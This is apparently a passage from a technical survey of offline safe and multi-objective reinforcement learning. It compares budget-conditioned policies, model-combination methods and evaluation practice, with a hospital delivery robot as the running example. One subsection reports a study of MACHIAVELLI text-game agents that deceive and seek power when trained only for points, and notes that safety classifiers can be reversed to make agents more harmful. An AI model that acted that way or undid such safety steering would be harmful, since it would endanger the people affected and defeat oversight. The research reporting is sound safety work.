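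No stage is best for every task, so the reasons to keep separate critics for deliveries and collisions are mostly practical. Engineers can inspect the collision estimate by itself and correct it without changing the delivery estimate.

### How the critic fails

The collision estimate needs the most scrutiny at the cautious end of the scale, because under the preference (0.1, 0.9) an error of one collision counts as much as an error of nine deliveries. If the critic wrongly predicts that a manoeuvre missing from the data is harmless, the robot has the strongest incentive to try it at the setting meant to be safest. Safe actions that are rare in the data are also hard to learn. If drivers braked at the door in only 3% of cases, the critic has little evidence on braking, and the cloning loss pulls the policy away from it at every setting.

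In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) say that biased estimates of cumulative cost are one reason learners break safety limits, even when they can collect new data. Their method includes a critic that predicts a distribution of costs instead of a single average.

Another approach is to learn only from recorded actions, with a loss that weights overestimates and underestimates differently. *V-OCBF* (2025), a method for learning safety filters from recorded data, favours the better outcomes in the data, and the paper warns that doing so too strongly makes the learner trust lucky ones. At the blind corner, where the average is 0.1 collisions, a loss that weights outcomes better than the estimate nine times as heavily as worse ones gives an estimate of 0.01. Reversing the weights gives 0.5. Yang, Liu and colleagues chose their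 loss in LexiSafe to avoid underestimating cost, which is right for a safety objective.

Tests on real hospital records have so far provided little support for value functions. In *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, Bansal and Sharma (2025) trained policies on intensive-care data to balance survival against length of stay, then estimated the results from the records without treating any patients. On one estimator, a version of PEDA's transformer scored 0.53 to 0.64 across preferences, while two conditioned forms of conservative Q-learning scored 0.23 to 0.42. On the other, one of the Q-learning methods scored highest at five of the 11 preferences, but many confidence intervals were too wide to separate the methods. The first estimator is a value function fitted to the same records, so it may share the weaknesses of the policies it evaluates.

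Some failures are easy to see. The value estimates may grow without limit, or opposite preferences may produce nearly the same behaviour. A predicted safety return above zero is also a clear error, since it would mean a negative number of collisions, and engineers can prevent it by building an upper limit of zero into the network. A low training error does not rule out failure. In Bonin and colleagues' experiments, the critics that relabelling harmed most were the ones that fitted the achieved preferences best.

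Overestimated deliveries are harder to detect. If the critic predicts 40 deliveries and no recorded shift has more than 30, the critic may have correctly combined two good half-shifts or overestimated the value of something nobody tried. Engineers can trace the predicted shift step by step and check whether the records contain similar actions in similar states. Where the records contain none, only a trial can show whether the prediction is correct.

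## Conditioning the policy on a safety budget

PEDA's networks already take the number of future collisions as one entry of the requested return. In a budget-conditioned policy, the user sets that entry directly. The ward manager enters "at most three collisions this shift", and the network chooses each action based on the state and the number of collisions the robot is still allowed. The network learns from the records which kind of driving leads to which collision total.

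### Spending the budget

Suppose the manager asks for 30 deliveries with at most three collisions, which the moderate driving style achieves. The software subtracts each cost from the manager's budget as it occurs, just as PEDA counts down the requested return. In training, each recorded step includes the cost the driver went on to incur, so nobody has to label the data.

| Point in the shift | Deliveries still requested | Collisions left |
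|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 3 |
| After 10 deliveries and one collision | 20 | 2 |
| After 14 deliveries and three collisions | 16 | 0 |
| After 15 deliveries and four collisions | 15 | −1 |

In the second row, the network imitates drivers who went on to make 20 more deliveries with two more collisions. In the third, it should imitate drivers who had no more collisions that shift, which probably means driving very slowly. A policy conditioned on a fixed weight cannot adjust to bad luck in this way. The policy that makes six trips and then parks needs the same kind of running count. This count lets a budget limit a single shift as well as the average over many.

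The count of minus one in the last row never appears in the drivers' data, because no driver can have a negative number of collisions still to come. The input is therefore out of distribution just when the robot most needs to be careful. Engineers can avoid this by stopping the count at zero. They also have to rely on the robot's collision sensor, because if it misses a collision, the robot drives as if that collision were still allowed.

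### When the requested reward does not fit the budget

The requested number of deliveries can conflict with the safety budget, for example if no recorded driver made 16 deliveries in the rest of a shift without a collision. Training a network only to copy drivers doesn't teach it to give up deliveries rather than safety, because both numbers in its training data described what happened next. For the same reason, it treats the budget as a target rather than a limit. Given a budget of three collisions, it copies drivers who had three, even if others made as many deliveries with one.

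Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first added the remaining cost to the inputs of an ordinary Decision Transformer. They tested it on five tasks in which simulated robots run or circle within set boundaries. The network exceeded its budget of 10 on all five tasks, and its average cost was 4.4 times the budget. On the task with a running car, the cost was about 118.

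CDT adds impossible requests to the training data. The algorithm draws a cost budget and a reward higher than any recorded episode earned at that cost. It then adds a copy of the most rewarding episode within the budget, labelled as if it had fulfilled the request. For a request of 36 deliveries and four collisions, the copy would be a moderate shift, with six added to its remaining deliveries and one to its remaining collisions at every step. The network learns to answer an impossible request with the best recorded driving that stays within the budget. It learns to put cost before reward only from these examples, and nothing enforces that priority when the robot drives.

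The highest-reward episode within a budget is often a lucky one, so CDT draws from several episodes near the best and filters out outlier episodes with unusually high reward and low cost.

CDT stayed within the budget on all five tasks, with an average cost of 0.72 times the limit. Its reward was 83 on a scale where 100 is the best recorded episode, compared with 86 for the network that exceeded the budget. Without the relabelled copies, CDT also exceeded the budget on every task. A policy that imitated only episodes within the budget stayed within it too, but its reward was 71.

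### The first tests with changing budgets

Liu and colleagues then varied the budget without retraining. They compared CDT with conditioned behaviour cloning, which receives the budget for the whole episode and does not subtract costs as they occur. Behaviour cloning adapted somewhat to budgets within the range of recorded costs. When the budget exceeded the highest recorded cost, its cost rose steeply on the running car task and its reward fell on the other tasks. CDT's cost rose with the budget, stayed below it, and levelled off once the budget passed the highest recorded cost. Levelling off is the right response because the budget is a maximum that the policy need not reach.

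*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) removes the need to request a reward by hand. Its network predicts which returns are achievable with the remaining budget, samples several of them and proposes an action for each. A second network estimates the cost that would follow each action. SaFormer discards the actions whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget and, of the rest, takes the one with the highest predicted return.

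On data from the running robot HalfCheetah, with limits on total motor torque, SaFormer met 11 of 12 limits. It failed at a limit of 3,928, which only about one in ten episodes in a small dataset had met. If the check rejects every proposed action as too costly, the algorithm draws new ones, which does not help a robot that has no safe action left. For limits tighter than the data cover, the researchers propose further training with live episodes, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

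Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) present an online counterpart, CCPO, in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*. CCPO learns by interacting with the environment. It gives the policy the budget as an input and estimates values for budgets the learner has not trained on.

### Critics that take the budget as an input

*Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended budget conditioning to value-based learning. Its method, CCAC, gives the cost limit to both the actor and the critics. CCAC also models which states and actions go with which limit, and uses this model to restrain the actor and the critics where the data are sparse.

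Conditioning on a budget requires a more accurate critic than conditioning on a weight. With a weight, the actor only compares actions, so an error that affects all of them equally cancels out. The same error matters with a budget, because the learner compares the estimated cost with a fixed number. If the critic predicts one collision too few for every action, a robot with a budget of three collisions will have four.

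Discounting causes a related error. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 100 steps ahead counts as 0.37 of a collision, while the manager counts it as one. *C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) addresses this by reconstructing the undiscounted cost from discounted estimates.

Two later comparisons tested CCAC. The first set a limit of 10 on all 38 tasks of the DSRL benchmark, and CCAC stayed within it on 20. The second used ten tasks with two or three budgets each, and CCAC stayed within every budget on seven of the tasks. When CCAC exceeded the limit in the first comparison, it did so by a large margin, as the table further below shows.

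### RCDT: extra training signals for scarce behaviour

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a network like CDT can deliver what the operator requests. For an idealised network with unlimited data, the gap between the requested and the actual result is at most

C ε (1/α + 2) H².

Here H is the length of the episode, C is a constant, and ε is the chance per step that the world departs from its usual response. The important term is α, the chance that recorded behaviour from the same starting state achieves exactly the requested reward and cost. The bracket is 102 if one shift in 100 matches the request, and 10,002 if one in 10,000 does. The guarantee is therefore weakest for high reward at low cost, which is what managers most want. For cost, the theorem as written only limits how far the result falls below the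 request. Safety requires a limit on how far it rises above the request, which follows from applying the same argument to minus the cost.

Their method, RCDT, keeps CDT's countdown and adds three signals to its training. The first weights each recorded episode by

exp(aR) · sigmoid(b(c_lim − C)),

where R and C are the episode's reward and cost, c_lim is a reference cost, and a and b are constants. The sigmoid is a smooth step from 0 to 1. With a reference of three collisions and b = 1, it gives 0.88 for a shift with one collision, 0.5 for three and less than 0.01 for eight. The second signal favours actions to which a critic assigns a high return. The third penalises expected cost, at a price that adjusts to a reference level as in the constrained formulation. That reference level stays fixed during training and is separate from the budget that the operator enters later.

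On three tasks with speed limits, the first two signals raised both reward and cost, and the penalty then lowered the cost. For the swimming robot, the cost was 0.82 of the budget without the penalty and 0.46 with it, at the same reward.

Bai and colleagues tested RCDT on 34 DSRL tasks, leaving out the four in which a robot presses buttons. Each task had three budgets, either 20, 40 and 80 or 10, 20 and 40. Averaged over the three budgets, the ratio of cost to budget was below 1 on 29 tasks for RCDT and 23 for CDT. RCDT's largest gain in reward over CDT was on the driving tasks, where it averaged 0.69 and CDT averaged 0.40 (0 is the lowest return in the data and 1 the highest).

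Both methods used more of their cost budget when trained on less data. When the researchers kept only the best and worst 10% of the swimmer's episodes by reward, RCDT's cost rose from 46% to 94% of the budget and CDT's from 30% to 84%.

### SDGD: a limit on plans, with reward as a preference

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat the budget as an upper limit from the start. Their method, SDGD, is a diffusion planner, and it aims to draw each plan τ with probability

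p(τ | l) ∝ p_data(τ) · 1[C(τ) ≤ l] · exp(λR(τ)).

The first factor is larger for plans that resemble the data. The second is 1 for plans whose cost is within the limit l and 0 for all others, and the third is larger for plans with higher reward. If the four driving styles from the first section are equally common, the limit is three collisions and λ = 0.1, the planner would choose the moderate style 73% of the time, the cautious one 27%, and the other two never.

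A real network only approximates this. SDGD strengthens the limit's influence on each denoising step the same way MODULI does for preferences. A separate reward predictor then nudges the plan towards a higher return. When the predictor guided cost and the conditioning guided reward instead, the planner exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks tested.

Nudging a plan toward higher reward can push it over the cost limit, because high reward and high cost often occur together in the data. SDGD therefore subtracts a penalty from the recorded reward of any trajectory that incurs a cost in its first few steps, which the robot carries out before it plans again. The penalty is large enough to rank all of these trajectories below all the others. It is the same for every budget, so the reward predictor steers plans away from immediate collisions even when the manager has set a large budget.

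Chen and colleagues tested all 38 DSRL tasks with a cost limit of 10, which is stricter than most of the benchmark's usual limits. SDGD stayed within the limit on 36 tasks (95%). Each pair in the table gives the normalised reward, then the cost divided by 10.

| Task | CDT | CCAC | SDGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 (pressing buttons among hazards) | 0.17, 7.05 | 0.47, 33.25 | −0.04, 0.63 |
| CarRun (running under a speed limit) | 0.34, 1.44 | 1.68, 18.13 | 0.97, 0.03 |
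| Walker2dVel (walking under a speed limit) | 0.74, 0.32 | −0.01, 0.00 | 0.09, 0.98 |
| Driving, easy, medium traffic | 0.38, 0.00 | −0.06, 0.00 | 0.60, 0.39 |
| DroneCircle (circling inside a boundary) | 0.51, 1.57 | 0.31, 1.45 | −0.09, 4.56 |
| Average of 38 tasks | 0.41, 2.61 | 0.18, 5.38 | 0.33, 0.70 |
| Tasks within budget | 16 | 20 | 36 |

On CarButton1, CCAC's figure of 33.25 means a cost of about 332, while SDGD's cost was about six. The benchmark's loosest limit for this task is 80, less than a quarter of CCAC's cost. But SDGD's reward was lower than the worst recorded episode's. Two other methods also stayed within the limit, and their rewards were negative too.

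On CarRun, CCAC far exceeds the best recorded reward but incurs 18 times the permitted cost. On all nine driving tasks, it stays within budget but earns less reward than the worst in the data. Its reward is negative on 11 of the 20 tasks where it stays within budget, so counting those tasks overstates how well it performs.

The older methods also generally did poorly in this comparison. CDT exceeded the limit on three of the five tasks on which its own paper had reported success at the same limit. Differences in the data or tuning may explain this, so rankings within one comparison are more trustworthy than figures from different ones. CAPS, Chemingui and colleagues' method for switching between trained policies, stayed within the limit on 21 tasks. FISOR, which does not take the operator's budget as an input, did so on 27, more than every adjustable method except SDGD.

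Tests of changing limits were less extensive. On four tasks with limits of 10, 20 and 30, SDGD stayed within each limit and earned more reward as the limit rose. In another test, the limit changed from 1 to 3 to 10 during an episode, and the cost stayed below the current limit. However, SDGD makes only 2.1 decisions per second on a powerful graphics processor, so a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about 70 centimetres between decisions.

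### CORMA: several budgets at once

A hospital may want one budget for collisions and another for speeding. The obvious extension of CDT is to count down each budget separately. But the network still needs a requested reward as input, and a reward that is achievable within one budget may require exceeding the other.

Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, train one small network, or expert, for each budget. From the recent history and the amount left in its own budget, each expert predicts a bell curve over the achievable return. The experts learn from the cheaper half of the recorded episodes, measured by their own cost, and only from the most rewarding fifth of that half. A further network, the router, looks at the state and the share of each budget that remains, and assigns the experts weights α_i that sum to one. The method multiplies the curves, each raised to the power of its weight,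 which gives another bell curve with the mean

μ = Σ_i (α_i μ_i / σ_i²) / Σ_i (α_i / σ_i²).

Suppose the collision expert predicts 24 more deliveries with a standard deviation of 2, and the speed expert predicts 30 with a standard deviation of 4. With equal weights, the request is about 25 deliveries, which is closer to the collision expert's prediction because its standard deviation is smaller. That is still more than the 24 deliveries the collision expert predicts are achievable, so the router has to learn to give the tightest budget most of the weight.

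A Mamba network then chooses the action. Mamba is a type of sequence model whose computation grows in proportion to the length of its input, while a transformer's grows with the square of that length. CORMA takes 5 milliseconds to choose an action, and a multi-budget version of CDT takes 8.

The tests set budgets for collisions or boundary violations and for moving too fast, and most added one for moving too slowly. This last budget is useful in a test because a policy cannot meet it by standing still. In the main comparison, CORMA stayed within all its budgets on all ten tasks. In a more detailed test with five combinations of budgets on each of six tasks, it did so in 26 of 30 cases. It succeeded in all 15 cases with two budgets and in 11 of 15 with three, where it exceeded a budget by at most 9%.

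Ni and colleagues also deleted every recorded episode that met all the target budgets, so the policy had no complete example to copy. CORMA still met the budgets on all 12 tasks, while the extended CDT met them on one. This is good evidence that CORMA can combine safe parts of different episodes.

The evidence on new budgets is narrower. On nine tasks, the researchers tried combinations of budgets that differed from the recorded ones by up to 5%, and CORMA met them all. On a drone task, they extended this to 15%. These figures are root-mean-square changes, so a single budget could change by more. A manager who lowers the limit from six collisions to three makes a much larger change, of 50%.

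### How far to trust a stated budget

The best of these policies stay within their budgets on most benchmark tasks, but the usual scoring is lenient because it averages over budgets. A policy that ignored its budget and always incurred a cost of 33 would have costs of 1.65, 0.83 and 0.41 times the limit at limits of 20, 40 and 80. The average is 0.96, so the scoring used for RCDT would count the policy as safe. Nine of RCDT's 29 successes have averages between 0.95 and 1, so RCDT may have exceeded the tightest budget on some of them.

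Each score is also an average over episodes. In CORMA's main comparison, the highest cost on each task was between 0.89 and 0.98 of the budget. If a hospital robot averaged 5.7 collisions per shift with a budget of six, and its collisions were independent, it would exceed six in about 35% of shifts. The countdown should reduce this share by making the robot more careful as the budget runs out, but a manager could only confirm that by looking at the worst episodes, which these averages don't show.

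Policies exceed their safety budgets mainly when those budgets are tight. On the 34 tasks that the two large comparisons share, CDT was within budget on 23 when the scores covered limits from 10 to 80, and on 16 when the limit was always 10. Different teams ran the two tests, so the limit may not explain the whole difference, but SaFormer's failure and the theory behind RCDT also suggest that tight limits are harder to meet. A generous budget usually does less harm, since CDT stopped using more of its budget once it ran out of recorded examples.

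How much reward a policy gives up to keep cost low depends on the task. In CDT's first tests, staying within the budget reduced reward by three points out of 86. On the driving tasks in RCDT's comparison, FISOR used 8% of the permitted cost and earned a reward of 0.36, while RCDT used 71% and earned 0.69. On CarButton1, no method that stayed within the budget earned more than the worst recorded episode. Low reward can also result from the method rather than the budget. On Walker2dVel, SDGD earned almost nothing while using 98% of its budget, and CDT earned 0.74 with a third of SDGD's cost. It is therefore worth trying a second method on the same data before concluding that a budget is too strict for useful work.

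## Using several models instead of one

All the networks so far have taken the setting as an input. Engineers can also handle the trade-off outside the networks. They train separate models, such as one for deliveries and one for safety, and software combines the models' proposed actions each time the robot acts. The operator can still change the setting at any moment, and a new objective may need only one new model. But nobody has trained the combination itself, so it may do things that no single model would do.

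### One planner for each objective

*TORA* (Li, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) builds such a system from diffusion planners like the one that Yuan and colleagues conditioned on preferences. It trains one planner on the whole dataset and then fine-tunes a copy for each objective, using pairs of recorded segments labelled only by which had the higher return on that objective. To make a plan, it runs every planner at each denoising step and adds their outputs, weighted by the preference.

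The weighted sum follows from a standard result. Suppose the planner should choose the distribution of plans p that maximises

E_p[R_w(τ)] − β KL(p ‖ p_ref),

where R_w = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ is the weighted return of a plan τ and p_ref is the distribution of recorded plans. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p departs from p_ref, and β sets the price of departing. The best distribution is

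p_w(τ) ∝ p_ref(τ) · exp(R_w(τ) / β),

and the best one for objective i alone is p_i ∝ p_ref · exp(R_i / β). Raising each p_i to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ ∝ p_ref^(w₁ + w₂) · exp(R_w / β).

If the weights sum to one, the right side is p_w. With weights of 1 and 1, the right side would contain p_ref squared, and the planner would favour common recorded plans more strongly than the objective specifies. A diffusion planner uses the *score*, the gradient of log p, which points towards more probable plans. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the score of p_w is the weighted sum of the separate scores.

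This holds for finished plans, but the sampler spends nearly all its steps on noisy ones. Noise blurs each distribution, and the product of two blurred distributions generally differs from the blurred product. Suppose every plan uses either the main corridor or the service corridor. The deliveries planner picks the main corridor in 99% of plans, and the safety planner does so in 50%. With equal weights, the formula gives odds of √(99 × 1), or about 10 to 1, so 91% of the combined plans should use the main corridor. But when a plan is still almost pure noise, each score depends only on the average of that planner's plans, so the weighted sum steers towards the average of 99% and 50%, which is 74.5%. The error disappears as the noise does, but earlier steps may already have settled the choice of corridor. The two products agree at every noise level if the distributions are bell curves of equal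 width, which is unlikely when there are distinct routes.

Two further problems affect what the weights mean. First, like return conditioning, the distribution p_w favours plans that succeed by luck. Second, the fine-tuning labels record only which segment was better, not by how much. A segment with one fewer collision gets the same label as one with ten fewer, so a weight of 0.5 does not specify how many deliveries to give up to avoid one collision.

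On expert data from D4MORL, TORA's hypervolume was 1% to 2.5% lower than that of the policies that generated the data, on all four robots tested. Li and colleagues compare TORA mainly with imitation methods that had no preference input, and it beat the best of those on three robots. On HalfCheetah, it scored 5.71 million, close to the 5.78 million of the preference-conditioned MORvS(P). Leaving preferences out of training therefore reduced performance only slightly in these tasks, none of which has a safety objective.

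TORA and OASIS both kept their average cost within the limit on six safety tasks from DSRL. OASIS uses a diffusion model to generate safe, high-reward training data for an ordinary offline learner. It earned much more reward than TORA on two tasks (0.76 against 0.42, and 0.60 against 0.16), while TORA earned about twice as much on a third. But the researchers chose TORA's weights by testing several combinations in the simulator and keeping the one with the highest reward within the limit. A hospital would have to run the same search on a real robot, which would exceed the limit with some of the rejected weights.

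### Switching between policies to stay within a budget

CAPS, the method of Chemingui and colleagues, selects one model's action instead of blending them. In its simplest form, it has one policy that maximises reward and one that minimises cost. It also learns two value functions, Q_r for reward and Q_c for cost. At each step, both policies propose an action, and the software applies a rule:

```
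for each proposed action a:
    keep a if cost so far + Q_c(s, a) <= budget
if any actions remain:
    take the one with the highest Q_r(s, a)
otherwise:
    take the one with the lowest Q_c(s, a)
```

Q_c predicts how many more collisions the robot will have if it takes an action and then drives as carefully as it can. Suppose the budget is three collisions, and the robot has had one. Q_c predicts 1.6 more for the fast action and 0.8 more for the careful one. Both totals are within the budget, so the robot drives fast. After a second collision, the fast action would bring the total to 3.6, which exceeds the budget. The robot therefore tends to drive fast early in the shift and carefully later, whatever the corridors are like at those times. Q_r instead assumes that the robot will go on maximising deliveries, so CAPS may choose an action whose benefit depends on fast driving that the cost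 check will later forbid.

If Q_c is exact, the expected cost from the start of an episode is at most

max(budget, lowest achievable cost) + Tε,

where T is the number of steps. The term ε limits how much chance can change the lowest achievable future cost in a single step. It is zero in a deterministic world, where the guarantee is exact. In a hospital, a visitor can turn a safe step into a collision, so ε may be about one. Over 100 steps, the bound then allows 100 collisions more than the budget.

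Adding policies requires little extra training because most of the training goes into the value functions. Four policies did somewhat better than two, and eight added little more. The policies share most of their network, which improved overall performance but made the cost-minimising policy worse at avoiding cost. On one navigation task, sharing a network raised that policy's cost from near zero to about 20 and its reward from −0.1 to 0.33. That trade may be good for the average score, but CAPS relies on this policy when the cost budget is nearly gone.

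The two versions of CAPS kept the ratio of cost to budget, averaged over three budgets, below 1 on 34 and 30 of the 38 DSRL tasks. CDT, which uses a single network, did so on 19. With the tightest budgets, 5 or 10 depending on the task, the counts fell to 18 and 15 for CAPS and 11 for CDT. But in Chen and colleagues' comparison, the single planner SDGD met a tight limit on far more tasks than CAPS, so switching is not always better than conditioning.

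### Steering a policy that nobody may retrain

Sometimes there is no choice between one model and several, because the first model already exists and a regulator has approved it. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, studied how to adapt such a frozen policy to a new goal by combining it with a second policy:

π(a | s) ∝ π_frozen(a | s)^α · π_new(a | s)^(1 − α).

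This is TORA's product applied to single actions. If both policies are bell curves, the result is another bell curve whose centre is an average of theirs, each weighted by that policy's exponent divided by its variance. Suppose the frozen policy's curve is centred on 1.2 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a cautious policy's curve is centred on 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With α = 0.5, the robot drives at 1.04 metres per second. If both had a standard deviation of 0.1, it would drive at 0.8.

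Another common rule follows the new policy, but with a penalty of β for each unit of KL divergence from the frozen one. Hossain and colleagues show that its bell curve over actions has the same centre as that of the rule using α when β = α/(1 − α), so α = 0.9 corresponds to β = 9. The two curves differ only in width, so if the robot always takes the central action, α and β are the same setting on different scales.

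The researchers tested the rule on simulated robots with three goals: speed, efficiency and a balance of the two. Even when they chose the best α for each case afterwards, the combination beat the frozen policy in only four of 12 cases, tied in five and did worse in three. The gains ranged from 55 to 144 points. The losses were all on the speed goal and ranged from 291 to 2,030 points.

On datasets that included expert behaviour, the combination did worse than the frozen policy in at least eight of nine cases at every α. On one walking task, the frozen policy scored 4,920, while a combination that gave it an exponent of 0.9 scored 78 because the robot soon fell. A small change to each action can evidently ruin a finely balanced gait, so an operator cannot assume that a setting of 0.9 gives behaviour close to the approved policy's.

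Multiplying the two policies' bell curves is supposed to protect against a poor second policy, because an unsure policy has a wide curve and little influence. With a random second policy, the combination scored 1,500, against 1,411 for the frozen policy alone. A plain average of the two policies' outputs scored 164. But when the researchers added noise to the parameters of a trained second policy, the combination fell to 640, less than half the frozen policy's score. A damaged network can probably remain confident in bad actions. Because the rule favors confidence, a cautious policy that is unsure what to do can also be outweighed by a fast one that is sure.

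#### The price of ethical behaviour in text games

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, steered frozen agents away from harmful choices in ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures whose scenes carry labels for harms such as killing and deception. They first trained an agent in each game to score points. They also trained classifiers to predict from the text whether an action involves a particular harm, with an average accuracy of 89%. During play, the software mixes the agent's action probabilities with probabilities that favour harmless actions:

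π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_harmless(a).

This sum restrains the agent less than a product would. Suppose the agent would kill a guard with probability 0.9 and otherwise sneak past, and the classifier gives killing a probability of 0.01. With α = 0.5, the sum reduces the probability of killing to 0.46, while the product would reduce it to 0.23.

The table gives points as a percentage of those available. Violations and power-seeking are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100. Each steering row averages over agents that each avoid one kind of harm. The "conscience" is an earlier method that penalises harmful actions while the agent is learning the game.

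| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |

Steering at α = 0.5 lowered violations by 62 and the agent's score by 14 points, nearly half its total. The conscience lowered violations by 56 and the score by two points. Steering therefore lost about six times as many points per unit of reduction in violations. An agent that learns with the penalty can find another way to win, whereas steering interrupts a plan that may depend on the harmful step.

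Steering reduces the particular harm it targets more than the conscience does. At α = 0.5, it reduced deception from 142 to 79, while the conscience reduced it to 98. But agents that killed and injured less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. Mujtaba and colleagues also used the classifiers in reverse to make agents trained with a conscience more harmful, in some categories almost as harmful as those trained only for points. Whoever controls the steering can therefore remove much of the safety gained in training.

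### What one network loses by sharing

A single conditioned policy avoids these problems of combining models, but it has to use the same parameters for every preference. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* attributes the poor results of earlier conditioned policies to conflict between the objectives' training signals and to collapse, in which different preferences produce the same behaviour. The paper's method, D3PO, addresses both problems. It extends PPO, an online algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

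Suppose driving through a half-open door has an advantage of +2 for deliveries and −1.8 for safety. With weights of 0.5 each, these become +1 and −0.9, which sum to only 0.1. In the D3PO paper's experiments, such cancellation removed up to 50–65% of the signal, and the share of training steps in which the objectives' gradients pointed in opposing directions was often 30–55%. D3PO therefore applies PPO's clipping to each objective separately and applies the weights afterwards.

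These measurements do not show that sharing a network causes the damage. When an action helps one objective about as much as it harms another, the signal should be small, and a policy trained for that preference alone would receive the same signal. The paper's analysis also shows that weighting early or late gives the same update until PPO's limit takes effect. Late weighting still helped in D3PO's tests, where it raised hypervolume on a humanoid robot from 150,000 to 376,000. However, a similar change made results worse in one of the two simulators that Huang, Chen and colleagues used.

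Collapse, by contrast, is specific to conditioned policies. To prevent it, D3PO compares the action distributions for two nearby preferences w and w′ in the same state and adds a penalty to the loss:

[KL(π(· | s, w) ‖ π(· | s, w′)) − c · Σ_i |w_i − w′_i|]²,

where c is a constant. The penalty is zero when behaviour differs in proportion to the preferences. Without it, the humanoid gave a single trade-off at every setting, and hypervolume fell to 232,000. On the hopper and the four-legged robot, removing it lowered hypervolume by only 6% and 3%. The penalty ensures that the setting does something, but it does not ensure that the effect is the right one. It also demands a difference where there should be none, as in an empty corridor where every preference favours the same speed.

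#### Comparing the fronts

C-MORL, the method in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, keeps up to 200 policies. It trains a few with fixed preferences, then fills gaps in the Pareto front by improving one objective while holding the others above 90% of their previous returns. For a new preference, it selects the stored policy with the highest weighted return. In the paper's own tests, C-MORL had a higher hypervolume than every competing method, including those with a single conditioned policy, on all ten tasks.

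D3PO disputes the comparison because C-MORL's reported number of training steps doesn't account for the six to eight simulators it runs in parallel. D3PO reran C-MORL with the same total number of interactions as its own method.

| Task | C-MORL, original test | C-MORL, equal interactions | D3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, two objectives (×10⁵) | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| Hopper, three objectives (×10⁷) | 2.29 | 1.62 | 2.20 |
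| Four-legged robot, two objectives (×10⁵) | 3.13 | 0.59 | 2.88 |
| Four-legged robot, three objectives (×10⁷) | 4.09 | 0.99 | 3.65 |
| Humanoid (×10⁵) | 3.43 | 2.08 | 4.03 |
| Building heating, nine objectives (×10³¹) | 7.93 | 6.38 | 7.77 |

With equal interactions, the single policy performed better every time. C-MORL's original figures are higher than D3PO's on five of the six tasks, but they come from older versions of the robot simulators, so the figures for those tasks are only roughly comparable. Most likely, a shared policy needs less experience, and separate policies can catch up when they get enough. The saving may be smaller with a fixed dataset, because training requires no new interactions and every separate policy can learn from all the records. A shared function still matched separate training in Castelletti and colleagues' reservoir tests.

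C-MORL's scoring also favours collections. All the policies stored in a collection count towards its hypervolume, while a conditioned policy is scored only at a fixed list of preferences. With nine objectives and weights in steps of 0.5, that list has 45 entries. But large collections are not always necessary. On the two-objective robots, 20 stored policies reached at least 98% of the full collection's hypervolume. The figure was 86% on the three-objective four-legged robot and 64% in a fruit-picking game with six objectives.

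A collection can leave out dominated policies, an advantage that does not depend on the scoring. C-MORL tested a conditioned policy on the three-objective four-legged robot and found that most preferences gave results that some other preference dominated. An operator of that policy could choose a setting and get worse results on every objective than another setting would give. Engineers can prevent this by testing a conditioned policy at many settings and offering operators only the undominated ones, but the tests need a simulator or a real robot.

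A single conditioned policy is the sensible starting point for a hospital with a fixed dataset and settled objectives. Separate policies are better if each driving style needs formal approval, because engineers can test a short list of policies and retrain one without changing the others. Combining models makes most sense when objectives change often or the original policy has to stay frozen.

| | One conditioned policy | Many separate policies | Models combined at each step |
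|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | One run for all settings | One run or extension per policy; about 20 policies sufficed for two objectives | One planner per objective in TORA; two value functions and cheap policies in CAPS |
| Quality | Won with equal online experience; some settings give dominated results | Strong fronts with enough experience; gaps between policies | TORA came within 2.5% of the data's source policies; blending with an expert walker made it fall |
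| Adding an objective | Retrain the network | Keep the old policies and train more for the new trade-offs | Train one more model in TORA |
| Ease of testing | Test every setting on offer, and again after retraining | Test each policy once | Test the combinations, since tests of the parts do not cover them |

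## Measuring the Pareto front and testing obedience to the setting

Most of the comparisons so far use hypervolume, which scores the set of trade-offs a policy can reach. But a good set is of little use if the setting selects the wrong trade-off from it, so obedience to the setting needs a separate test. An operator who turns the hospital robot towards safety needs to know both what the robot can achieve and whether it will then drive more safely.

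### Sweeping the settings

The usual procedure tries many settings and keeps the best results:

```
for each of several training runs with different random seeds:
    for each setting w on an even grid:
        run n episodes with w held fixed
        G(w) = average return vector of these episodes
    drop every G(w) that another G(w) dominates
    compute the metrics from the vectors that remain
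report the mean and spread of each metric over the training runs
```

For two objectives, Zhu and colleagues tested 501 settings with five episodes at each, or 2,505 episodes per network, and used three training runs. If each episode were one shift, a hospital robot working three shifts a day would need more than two years to complete the episodes for one network. Even a policy trained without any interaction therefore needs a lot of interaction for testing. A hospital would have to build a simulator, test only a few settings, or estimate the returns from its records, as Bansal and Sharma did for intensive care.

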